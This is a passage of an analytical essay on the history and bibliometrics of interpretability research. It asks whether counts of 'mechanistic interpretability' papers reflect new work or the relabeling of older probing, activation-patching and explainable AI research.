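| Uses interventions, if the 19% refers to the 140 | About 27 | 8% |

These differences affect any estimate of relabeling. If 20 of the papers used the MI label and all 20 ran interventions, the adoption rate would be 8% by the first rule, 14% by the second, and 31% or 74% by the third, depending on which total the 19% refers to. A reader could conclude from the same 20 papers either that researchers on syntax had mostly ignored the label or that most of those entitled to it had adopted it.

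### Where the probing papers went

Graichen and colleagues report that publications on the topic peaked in 2022 and then declined. Their list of included studies gives a slightly different picture:

| Year | Studies listed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 30 |
| 2020 | 49 |
| 2021 | 67 |
| 2022 | 53 |
| 2023 | 56 |
| 2024 | 40 |
| 2025 (to 31 July) | 37 |

These entries add up to 334, three short of the total, and peak in 2021. The discrepancy may arise because the dates are somewhat imprecise (one paper cited as 2024 is listed under 2025) and a preprint can appear a year before the published version. In both accounts, fewer papers were appearing by 2024. But at the pace of its first seven months, 2025 would have ended with about 63 papers, close to the peak.

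The reviewers' search method may also exaggerate the decline. The six earlier reviews whose reference lists they used date from 2020 to 2025, so a 2019 paper could appear in all six lists, but a 2024 paper could appear in two at most.

The number of probing studies fell much faster than the number of studies of grammar in language models overall. Probing studies of bidirectional models dropped from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The January version gave these figures as 24 and 9, so recoding or late additions changed the counts but not the trend. It is unclear whether these researchers changed their methods, renamed their work or left the subject.

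Renaming alone should not produce such a drop. The coders looked at what each paper did, so they should still have classified a plain probing study with a new title as probing. They could have made some errors, because "internal dynamics" is a vague phrase and a coder might apply it to a paper that presents its probes as a study of mechanisms. But it would take many such errors to account for 16 missing papers in one year.

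Researchers leaving the subject doesn't explain the first year of the drop very well either. The total number of papers on the list rose from 53 in 2022 to 56 in 2023, so other kinds of work increased. Departures could explain more of the fall to 40 papers in 2024.

A change of method is therefore the best explanation for 2023, though some labs may have added a method without giving up probes. Under the sorting rule, a lab that kept its probes and added one experiment on the model's internals moved from the probing category to the mechanistic one. Counting the 147 studies that used any probes would measure the decline better, but the written results do not break them down by year.

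The figures of 27 and 11 also reflect a change of model, since they cover only bidirectional models. Once researchers moved from BERT to GPT-style models, their studies no longer counted toward these figures, whatever method they used. Graichen and colleagues found hardly any pure probing studies of causal models. They suspect this is a historical accident, because most work on those models dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing on its own had become less common. They add that many of the mechanistic papers they reviewed include some probing.

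They suggest that probing lost favour because researchers became more aware of its limits, and they point to an influential critique that Yonatan Belinkov published in 2022. The timing fits, but criticism of probes had been in print since at least 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave people who studied language models many other things to work on. A single drop between two years isn't enough evidence to distinguish these causes.

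Following individual researchers would help show who stayed with the subject. Manning, who worked on the structural probe, also co-authored a 2025 paper in the collection whose title reports that probing for syntax "fails to explain performance on targeted syntactic evaluations". He stayed but changed how he studied syntax, or at least what he was willing to conclude from a probe. Tracing everyone behind the 27 papers of 2022 would give a count, but the collection covers only syntax, so a researcher who went on to study how models recall facts would seem to have left, even if the methods were the same.

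The review's database records the title, abstract and year of every paper, so anyone could search it for "mechanistic interpretability" and calculate the share of its papers that used the label each year. The number of these papers published each year fell between 2021 and 2024, while the label was spreading through the wider field. Any growth in the number of labelled papers on syntax in those years must therefore have come from a rising adoption rate. The review's count of 140 mechanistic papers cannot show whether this happened, because Graichen and colleagues deliberately ignored the labels researchers gave their own work.

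## NLP researchers who took up the label

Some researchers who studied grammar in language models began calling their work mechanistic. The explanation begins with two communities that studied the same models for several years and hardly talked to each other.

### Two communities, the same models

NLP researchers began publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about language around 2016. Most of the early studies dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers struggled to find an audience until the BlackboxNLP workshop first met in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. Transformers also drew attention to the research, because they quickly rose to the top of the standard rankings and people wanted to know how they worked.

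Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision, where few people followed research on language. Saphra found that over three times as many papers in the 2020 proceedings of the machine learning conference ICML cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Someone working on image classifiers at the time could easily have missed BlackboxNLP.

Many of the people who followed Olah's group into language models came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better might reduce it. Few NLP researchers visited the forums and chat groups where these new researchers shared their results. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that MI researchers took this absence for a lack of interest, while many NLP researchers didn't know that the MI community was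 growing. Popular MI guides also contributed to the separation, because their reading on language models started in 2021 or 2022 and a newcomer who relied on them would have missed about five years of work.

### Complaints of reinvention

When MI researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, some NLP researchers thought the work repeated earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint several of their social media posts. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in one post were old, apart from its use of an autoencoder, and suspected that many of the findings didn't need one. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion and a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others ignored a large body of work from the previous five years.

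Saphra and Wiegreffe quote five such posts from 2023 and one from 2024. These show that people were annoyed, but not how much MI research repeated older work. Belinkov's target appears to be the paper on representation engineering, an awkward example because Zou and colleagues presented that approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe sympathize with the complaints, but concede that MI studies of attention heads support their results with causal tests more often than the older studies did.

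Reinvention and relabeling both make a field look as if it is learning faster than it is. Unlike relabeling, reinvention produces a new paper, so it raises the content count as well as the label count, even if readers learn little from the paper.

At its 2023 meeting, BlackboxNLP tried to bring the two sides together by holding a panel on mechanistic interpretability and inviting MI researchers to take part. Belinkov had already urged them to submit to NLP venues, arguing that shared conferences would help the field even where people disagreed about methods. On the panel, Nanda conceded that MI researchers were making more effort to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the specialized NLP venues with similar aims. ACL's rules on preprints, which it has since relaxed, had put some of them off. A year after the panel, Saphra and Wiegreffe still reported in the slides for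 their talk that MI researchers "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP.

If few newcomers from the MI community submit to NLP venues, papers there that use the label are more likely to come from established NLP groups and their students, which makes relabeling easier to measure. The two groups are much harder to tell apart at ICML or on a preprint server.

### Activation patching before it had the name

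Activation patching is the best-documented case of an older method that people later regarded as mechanistic. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to find out which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce gender bias. They borrowed the idea from medical statistics. If a drug causes headaches and the headaches lead patients to take aspirin, the drug may affect their health both directly and through the aspirin. Mediation analysis separates these two effects. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin, between the model's input and its output.

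In one example, the model has to continue the sentence "The nurse said that". The researchers measure its bias as

y = P(he)/P(she).

In today's terms, the clean run uses the prompt "The man said that" and the corrupted run uses the nurse sentence. The patched run repeats the nurse sentence with one activation from the clean run. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the third is invented to show the calculation.

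| Run | Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |
| Corrupted | The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| Patched (invented) | The nurse said that, with one activation from the clean run | 5.6% | 20.0% | 0.28 |

Vig and colleagues define the indirect effect of the patched component as the proportional change in y:

IE = y(patched)/y(corrupted) − 1.

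In the invented row, the effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, so the patch doubled the ratio. Replacing the word "nurse" has a total effect of about 93, so this component would carry only a small part of the bias. The researchers averaged these effects over many prompts. For neurons, they used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

Later MI papers often report how much of the gap between the two original runs a patch closes:

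(y(patched) − y(corrupted))/(y(clean) − y(corrupted)).

Here that would be 0.14/12.96, or about 1%. For any single prompt, the two formulas rank a model's components in the same order, because they differ only in what they divide by. The experiment is the same as in 2020 except for its name and scale.

Vig and colleagues found that the bias was concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. A version with random weights showed no such concentration, so the pattern came from training. In 2019, Vig had looked at visualizations of attention and connected one of the three most influential heads with working out whom a pronoun refers to. Within a year, Vig had gone from inspecting attention to intervening on it, while still working within NLP and without giving the research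 a new name.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation for a different purpose, to test whether BERT had learned a particular rule about negation. If the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm can solve all such examples by working out which of the two words is broader, storing the answer, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

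If BERT runs this algorithm, it must store the relation between the two words somewhere. The researchers first used probes, but these could read the relation almost everywhere they were tried, so they couldn't show where BERT used it. The researchers then copied the activations at one location from BERT's run on one example into its run on another, which they called an interchange intervention. If BERT used the relation stored at that location, its answer should flip when the two examples had different relations and stay the same otherwise.

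After preliminary tests at 36 locations, Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising one and ran the experiment on every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million in all. The largest group they found in which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted for every pair had 98 examples, less than 4% of the total, though their search method was too crude to rule out larger groups. Even a group a quarter of that size would have been extremely unlikely by chance, so the match was real but partial. They claimed only that BERT "partially embeds" the rule, and wrote that their method was "not yet formally grounded".

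In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe correct Nanda's attribution of activation patching to ROME, naming Vig's and Geiger's papers as the first to apply it to neural networks. Both papers first appeared in April 2020, a month after Olah's label, and Geiger's, a study of negation, was later published at BlackboxNLP. Belinkov co-authored both Vig's paper and ROME, so even by Nanda's account the method came partly from NLP research.

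Other kinds of intervention are older still. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a recurrent network's internal states as it processed text, which made the network better at matching verbs to their subjects. The new values came from the probe rather than from another run, so this was not patching. The work shows that NLP researchers were dissatisfied with plain probes before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was known.

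This makes the shift away from probing harder to interpret. An NLP lab that replaced its probes with patching in 2023 may have learned the technique from MI researchers, or from NLP colleagues who had used it for three years. If the lab also started calling its work mechanistic, it may have done so for reasons that had little to do with the change in method.

### Why academics took the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who title one section of their paper "We are all mechanistic now", say NLP researchers adopted the term mostly because it brought students and grants. At some elite universities, student societies discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals, so the paper's half-joking list of attractions includes "free pizza". Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions of dollars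 in grants for mechanistic interpretability research.

Two members of the NLP interpretability community wrote this account, and their own earlier papers appear in it. It isn't based on a count of authors. They did get comments from Olah, Nanda and Belinkov, so people on both sides had a chance to object. But they cite only a 2024 post by Nanda for the statement that many NLP researchers began using the term to join the MI conversation. In that post, Nanda welcomes the term's use by people who "don't seem to identify as EA at all" (EA is effective altruism). This is evidence that the label had spread, but Nanda doesn't say that these people were veterans of NLP interpretability, or why they had adopted it.

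In their talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe asked audience members to raise their hands if they identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then if they identified with the MI community. This seems to be the closest anyone in the debate has come to surveying who uses which name, but the slides don't include the results.

The incentives to adopt the label are real, and some researchers probably responded to them, though it is unclear how many. A researcher could also have taken up the term because reviewers expected it, because a new student already used it, or because it seemed accurate.

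### A theory paper with a new title

Geiger and colleagues renamed the main theoretical paper on causal abstraction. They first posted it in January 2023 as *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. By October 2024, when Saphra and Wiegreffe cited it, its title was *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The Journal of Machine Learning Research published it under that title in May 2025.

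The Stanford research programme had gone by other names for years. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* presents the group's papers from 2020 to 2022 as an answer to the shortcomings of explanation methods in AI. Geiger's (2023) Stanford doctoral thesis on the same programme, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, also does not use "mechanistic" in its title.

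The paper's content also changed, though less than its new title suggests. The first version had three authors and presented the theory as a foundation for explainable AI. It already covered when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network, as well as explanations in terms of circuits. The published version, by Geiger and colleagues, has eleven authors and a more general theory. Earlier versions of causal abstraction worked by replacing the mechanism that sets a variable's value. When a network spreads one concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts, replacing a neuron's value disturbs all of them. In the new theory, an intervention can modify a mechanism without replacing all of it, so a researcher can change one concept and leave the others alone.

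Much of the added material comes from the MI literature. The published version formally defines polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. It also adds sparse autoencoders, which became popular in MI only after Bricken and colleagues' work in 2023. Only part of the paper was therefore relabeled. The core of the theory already existed under another name, and the authors then extended it to the questions MI researchers were asking.

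They also give a reason for using the term that is unrelated to grants. They prefer its narrow causal sense, and they list their own 2020 study of negation among the work that fits it, though they acknowledge in a footnote Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument that the label often signals membership of a community. In effect, they claim that the label already described their research. Someone who accepts the causal definition could reasonably see the relabeling as a correction, since the 2020 study already met that definition when it was published.

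The new title raises the label count by one but does not change M, the number of papers on the subject, because the paper already met most definitions of the subject. Which year gains the extra labeled paper depends on the database. A search by current title that dates preprints by their first posting will count the paper under January 2023, when its title did not yet include the label. A search by journal date will count it under 2025. If many authors retitled their preprints in this way, a search run today would make the label look more common in earlier years than it was and would miss some of the relabeling it was meant to find.

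The journal lists both "Mechanistic Interpretability" and "Explainable AI" among the paper's keywords, so searches for either field will count it.

### Other established researchers

Belinkov's publications show a more gradual change. Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis on the internal representations of translation and speech systems occasionally used the word "mechanisms" in its ordinary technical sense. The causal mediation paper followed in 2020 and ROME in 2022. In 2024 Belinkov, Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle presented a paper at ICML's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop on how to tell whether a circuit faithfully reproduces what the full model does. That question came from the MI literature on circuits, but Belinkov had been measuring the causal effects of individual components since 2020.

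David Bau, who worked on ROME, helped organize the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop in 2024. That same year, he and Belinkov co-wrote a survey with Mueller and colleagues that originally had "causal interpretability" in its subtitle. Bau's use of both terms suggests that the choice of label depended partly on the audience, although the survey's first version gave a technical reason for distinguishing them.

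By the summer of 2024, established NLP researchers were helping to run the MI community's events. The organizers of that year's ICML workshop included Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher known for work on how transformers store facts, as well as Nanda and the physicist Max Tegmark.

Andreas is harder to classify. In 2023, the year of the joke about reinventing probing, Andreas co-authored a paper with Tegmark and others whose title included the phrase "two stories in mechanistic explanation of neural networks". In 2024 Andreas wrote on social media that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability still wasn't clear, and that it seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network. The posts suggest something closer to bemused tolerance of the label than an embrace of it, though a keyword search might well count the 2023 paper as an embrace.

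These few researchers are prominent, and their names came up because they were already part of this history. Their cases show that established researchers took up the term between 2023 and 2024, usually while also changing something about their work. None of the cases is simply an old probing paper with a new title. Such papers may be more common among less prominent researchers, whose title changes nobody has written about.

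### How large the pool was

The number of papers that could have been relabeled depends on how large NLP interpretability already was. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured this by sorting papers from 2018 to 2023 by track at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. The interpretability track began in 2020 with 90 papers and grew 78% to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. It had 477 papers in total, making it the sixth largest of 27 tracks.

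Part of the increase came from a change in track names. In 2023, EMNLP added a track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", which Mosbach and colleagues counted as interpretability. Some of its papers may have been about building language models, and these would have gone to other tracks in 2020. But the figures leave out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences and the forums, so the full pool was larger than 160 papers a year.

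The research was also more varied than the word "interpretability" suggests. The researchers included any work meant to deepen understanding of NLP systems, such as studies of how models handle unusual inputs. Many of these papers did not examine a model's internals and would not count as mechanistic even under the broad technical definition.

Still, if a quarter of the 2023 papers had taken up the label, the two conferences alone would have contributed 40 labelled papers without anyone doing more research. The figures also show that the older field was growing under its own name, so some papers that later carried the MI label would reflect real growth in NLP interpretability. A simple contrast between newcomers and relabelers leaves out that growth.

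Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024. Most (61%) did not work on interpretability themselves, and the largest group (41%) were PhD students. Asked to name papers that had influenced them, respondents mentioned 29 papers more than once. The researchers sorted these by theme, and a paper could have several:

| Theme | Share of the 29 papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
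| Analysis of representations | 34% | 10 |
| Probing | 24% | 7 |
| Interventions | 17% | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17% | 5 |

By this measure, MI was a visible part of what NLP researchers read in early 2024, but a smaller part than probing. Papers take time to become influential, though, and 29 papers are too few for fine comparisons. The respondents also chose to answer a survey about interpretability, so they probably liked it more than most of their colleagues did. Nearly all of them (133) considered it important.

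The survey describes the field as "model analysis and interpretability research" and lists mechanistic interpretability as one topic in it, along with probing, attribution methods and several others. Geva, who helped organize the ICML workshop that summer, co-wrote the survey. So in the year when Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that everyone was mechanistic now, other NLP researchers were still using the term for one branch of a larger subject. If that usage was typical, many NLP interpretability researchers had not yet relabeled their work.

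### What the newcomers brought

The main objection to explaining the rise by relabeling is that the MI community did expand the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit it with much of the recent growth in interpretability research and write that the interest and opportunities it created should not be taken for granted, so their paper is not proof that MI is old work under a new name.

The newcomers brought new research questions as well as more researchers. Before 2021, NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, such as attending to the previous word. In their work on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together. This led to a large literature on circuits, including papers by NLP researchers who adopted this research question from MI along with the label "mechanistic".

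Sparse autoencoders are probably the best example of growth that relabeling cannot explain. After Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results in 2023, other researchers trained autoencoders on larger models, released them for public use and tried to improve them. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. The general idea wasn't new, since NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations of words since at least 2018, but it seems unlikely that the same eleven projects would have appeared that year if Anthropic had published nothing.

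The case is weaker for training dynamics, the study of how a network's abilities develop as it learns. MI researchers made this a characteristic interest, notably through Nanda and colleagues' study of modular arithmetic. However, in 2019 Saphra had already published on how language models change during training, and other NLP researchers followed in 2020. The MI community seems to have expanded an existing subject.

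Funding is the hardest of these contributions to assess because it can support new work or encourage the relabeling of existing work. A grant for mechanistic interpretability (MI) may pay for a student who would otherwise have worked on something else, or it may pay an established lab to continue its existing work under a label the funder prefers. The resulting papers would carry the same label, and their acknowledgements would look the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that the AI safety community may one day turn away from MI and withdraw some of its funding. That would help distinguish the two cases, since relabeled work should then return to its older names, while work that depended on the new money should stop.

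## Explainable AI and the counts in Scopus and Web of Science

Explainable AI was a larger field than NLP interpretability, and its researchers could also have taken up the label. The two leading NLP conferences published 160 interpretability papers in 2023. For the same year, a literature search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,274 papers with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and nine with "mechanistic interpretability" in the research database Web of Science.

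### How they searched

They began with a rough search of Web of Science, then narrowed the period to 2015–2025 and tried Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed. They ran the main Scopus search on 17 April 2025 and included preprints. They put every search phrase in quotation marks.

Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone was too broad, and adding "neural networks" left out too many relevant papers. The final search combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". It excluded PubMed because someone would have had to separate the AI papers from the medical ones by hand. One of the unwanted papers combined machine learning with mechanistic models to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The final search has a similar weakness, since a paper like that may well contain the words "machine learning" too.

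Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say the counts miss relevant work because some of it appears in forum posts that the databases don't list, some uses older methods that only later came to count as mechanistic, and some is by researchers who don't know the term "mechanistic interpretability". Their own table of milestones in the field includes Vig and colleagues' 2020 study applying causal mediation analysis to GPT-2, whose title contains neither "mechanistic" nor "interpretability".

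### The curves and the counts

For Scopus, they plot the yearly number of papers with "mechanistic interpretability", alone and in combination with "machine learning". The numbers grow notably from 2020. They attribute the gap between the two curves to the term's breadth, but the narrower search could also miss relevant papers, because a paper about circuits in a language model need not mention "machine learning" in its abstract. The final point covers only the first three and a half months of 2025.

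They link the growth since 2020 to the introduction of the term for neural networks. If they are right, the curve partly reflects the spread of the term. A count of papers that use a new term starts near zero, however much research already exists, so it climbs steeply if researchers adopt the term at all.

The Web of Science counts are small enough to give in full:

| Year | "Mechanistic interpretability" | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | First as a share of second |
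|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 934 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 9 | 1,274 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 23 | 1,963 | 1.2% |

Over two years the MI count grew almost eightfold, while the explainable AI count roughly doubled. MI gained 20 papers and explainable AI gained 1,029.

The MI figures are also somewhat unreliable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a total of 24 papers as of 17 April 2025, but the three yearly counts add up to 35. The yearly counts may come from a later search, since the explainable AI counts date from 8 May, but 11 more papers in three weeks would be a large increase from 24.

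### Which way the errors push

Leaving out relevant papers makes every year's count too low, but it distorts growth only if the share left out changes. As more researchers learn the term, that share falls and the count grows faster than the research. The same happens when people turn forum posts into papers. A search that also requires "machine learning" can understate growth if MI researchers increasingly write "large language models" instead, because it will miss a larger share of their papers each year.

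A broad search makes the counts too high, and a steady number of irrelevant papers makes growth look too slow. If a search returns 20 biology papers every year while the relevant papers rise from 5 to 80, the total grows fourfold, from 25 to 100, although the relevant papers increased sixteenfold. Something like this probably happened in the early years. In their first search of Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found isolated papers matching "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning" from 2010 onwards, a decade before Olah's term appeared in public, so those papers must have used the phrase in another sense.

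If the number of irrelevant papers grows faster than the number of relevant ones, a broad search exaggerates growth instead. That could happen if more medical researchers combine machine learning with mechanistic models of disease.

Because the counts are so low, one misclassified paper can change the measured increase considerably. If one of the three papers from 2022 was about biology and all 23 from 2024 were about AI, the real increase was more than elevenfold, not eightfold.

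### One per cent of a large field

One per cent of the 1,963 explainable AI papers from 2024 is about 20, nearly as many as the 23 papers with the MI label that year. In an extreme case, other researchers would have written three labelled papers in both 2022 and 2024, and explainable AI researchers would have used the label in none of their papers in 2022 and 1% of them in 2024. The count would then have risen from 3 to 23, as it did, even if nobody had changed what they studied.

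This shows only what is possible. The 20 extra papers could as easily have come from five new labs that wrote four papers each. There are only 23 papers, so someone could look up every author's earlier publications in a day or two, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka don't report doing this.

Most explainable AI papers are also poor candidates for relabeling. For example, a hospital team might use SHAP, a standard method for scoring input features, to find out which blood test drove a prediction. The team would not have looked inside the model, so it would have trouble calling the result mechanistic. If one in ten explainable AI papers examined a model's internals (an invented share), the pool would shrink to 196, and 10% of those would have to be relabeled to produce 20 labelled papers. A rate that high is much less likely to arise by drift.

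The calculation also depends on the database. Another 20 MI papers would greatly increase the count in Web of Science, which has very few, but would make far less difference at the machine learning conferences, where the label is much more common.

### How explainable AI got its own name

"Explainable AI" is itself a name that people later applied to older work. In their first search, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two papers from 2017 and 22 from 2018 with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence". In the keynote talk *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, however, Samek (2025) lists 17 methods from 2013 to 2017 as the "First Wave of Explainable AI". Some of the original papers may have used a shorter form such as "XAI", which an exact search for the full phrase would miss, but most of these methods were probably given the label later.

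Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, describes the result. The terminology is much more recent than the research, but in the years before 2023 the community converged on keywords that made its papers easier to find automatically. Jacovi used them to build a collection of 5,199 papers, up to the end of 2022:

| Step | Papers added |
|---|---|
| Search of titles and abstracts for at least two of 20 keywords | 3,101 |
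| Existing reading lists | 766 |
| Hand-picked from the 2,000 works that those papers cited most | 648 |
| Citations and references that matched two keywords | 709 |
| Errors removed | −25 |

In a random sample of 100 papers from the first step, 99 were on the subject, so the search was hardly too broad, but it missed many relevant papers. The reading lists and hand-picking added 1,414 papers, or 27% of the collection, that the first search had not returned. Some of these may have contained one keyword, in which case a looser search would have caught them. Nobody knows how many papers all four steps missed, but Jacovi expects there were many, especially less-cited papers and those with different terminology.

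Even after a field settles on a vocabulary, a careful keyword search can miss a substantial share of its papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka probably missed a larger share than Jacovi did, because they used one search phrase where Jacovi used 20, and MI's label was younger in 2024 than explainable AI's was in 2022.

The explainable AI count in Web of Science doubled between 2022 and 2024, but given Jacovi's history, some of that increase may also come from wider use of the term. The count is therefore a poor measure of how fast interpretability research was growing.

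### From heatmaps to neurons in Berlin

One of the best-known explainable AI groups has put "mechanistic" in a title. In 2015, researchers at TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), also in Berlin, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction backwards through a network. If zⱼₖ is the amount that neuron j contributed to neuron k in the next layer, then in the basic version neuron j receives the relevance

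Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ.

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron with relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. At the input layer, every pixel has a score, and these scores form a heatmap. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a history of this research, recounts how such explanations revealed that an image classifier recognized horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures.

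LRP calculates a relevance for every neuron on the way down to the pixels, but its heatmap shows only the relevance of the pixels. The group's 2023 method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), uses the neurons too. It finds the neurons that matter most for a prediction, collects images for which each is highly relevant, and draws a separate heatmap for each neuron. This was a real change of method, from explaining which pixels mattered to explaining what parts of the network do. Samek, one of the group's leaders, presents it as the "Second Wave of XAI".

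The paper with "mechanistic" in its title came two years later. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated the work of interpreting neurons. For each neuron k, SemanticLens collects a set Eₖ of images that activate it strongly and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It then passes them through F, a second model that places images and text in a shared space, and averages the results:

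ϑₖ = (1/|Eₖ|) Σ F(x), summed over the images x in Eₖ.

The vector ϑₖ represents what the neuron responds to. Because text can be represented in the same space, a researcher can type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors lie closest to it. In one image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found that the category "ox" relied partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. When they generated pictures with all three and no ox, the model still ranked "ox" among its top five guesses more than half the time.

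SemanticLens meets the broad technical definition of MI because it studies activations, but it fits the causal definition less well. In the ox example, relevance scores estimate how much each neuron contributed, and the test with generated pictures changed the input, not the neurons.

The paper applies the new name to its own work only in the title. Its keywords include "Explainable AI" but no mechanistic term, and its introduction mentions explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as separate fields. Fraunhofer HHI and Samek both present SemanticLens as the latest phase of explainable AI, without using the word "mechanistic". But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include it in their survey of mechanistic interpretability techniques, alongside the logit lens.

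This is a mild case of relabeling, since the group had been working towards SemanticLens for years and would very likely have built it under any name. But it adds nothing to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's label count. The paper's title contains "mechanistic understanding", and the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability" does not appear in the title, abstract or keywords, so a search of those fields misses the paper.

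Sebastian Lapuschkin, one of its authors, also co-authored Prisma, a software toolkit whose title does include "mechanistic interpretability" and which was presented at the first workshop on MI for vision. Prisma was new software built jointly with MI researchers, so it looks more like collaboration than relabeling.

### Gradients return

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" (MI) to distinguish the field from work on saliency maps, many of which rely on gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel changes. MI researchers now apply the same calculation to a network's internal parts, mainly to save time.

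Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component. Testing each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 takes 144 runs per prompt. A method called attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If m is the measure of the output, z₁ the component's normal activation and z₂ its replacement, patching the component changes m by approximately

(z₂ − z₁) · ∂m/∂z,

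with the gradient taken at z₁. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for every component. The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line between the two activations, so it can go badly wrong when the replacement is very different from the original. Researchers can then check the highest-scoring components by patching them properly.

MI researchers now routinely use gradients. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that they usually measure a neuron's importance by its activation or its gradient. The NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models* describes MI as a kind of attribution. It places attribution to input features under explainable AI, attribution to training examples under data-centric AI, and attribution to internal components under MI, and treats the three as separate communities with a shared goal.

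Olah's original distinction remains, because researchers can use a score for an attention head, but not a score for a pixel, to decide where to look for a mechanism. But the return of gradients makes it easier for an explainable AI group to move into MI. A team with ten years' experience of gradient methods can apply them to neurons instead of pixels and produce a paper that many MI researchers would recognize as MI. Whether that counts as relabeling depends on whether the team would have turned to neurons anyway, as the Berlin group did.

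### The same people at different workshops

Explainable AI conferences show little sign of a general relabeling as mechanistic interpretability. The 2026 call for papers of the World Conference on Explainable AI, which the French research network GDR IASIS posted, lists more than 100 topics, including "Auto-encoders & latent spaces explainability" and the decomposition of neural networks, but not mechanistic interpretability. Special sessions may have their own topics, so the main list isn't conclusive. The conference is also small compared with the field. Its 2025 proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contain 96 papers, so about a fifth of them would have to use the label to produce 20 labelled papers.

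Where the label does appear, explainable AI organizers tend to treat MI as a neighbouring field. ENNS's *Explainable Neurosymbolic AI (X-NeSy)*, which announces an explainable AI session at a 2026 neural network conference, welcomes work from "related fields" and names MI as one of them. The organizers of an MI workshop also distinguish the two, writing in Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a funding proposal, that their subject goes beyond "traditional XAI methods".

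Researchers move easily between explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability (MI). At the MI vision workshop, Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth presented a paper on separating the concepts that share a channel in an image classifier. Such polysemantic channels are a typical MI problem, so the paper belonged to MI by topic as well as by venue. All three also kept using the older name, as organizers of ECCV's *3rd Workshop on Explainable CV (eXCV)*, held in September 2026.

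MI work that appears under other labels is harder to detect with a keyword search. In June 2026 Jin and Harrasse (2026) gave a talk in Imperial College London's XAI seminar series about circuits and attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another. The talk was about MI by almost any definition, although the series was named for explainable AI. Their slides list papers such as "Competition of Mechanisms" and "The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction". A title search for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss both.

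## Two counts of papers at the main AI conferences

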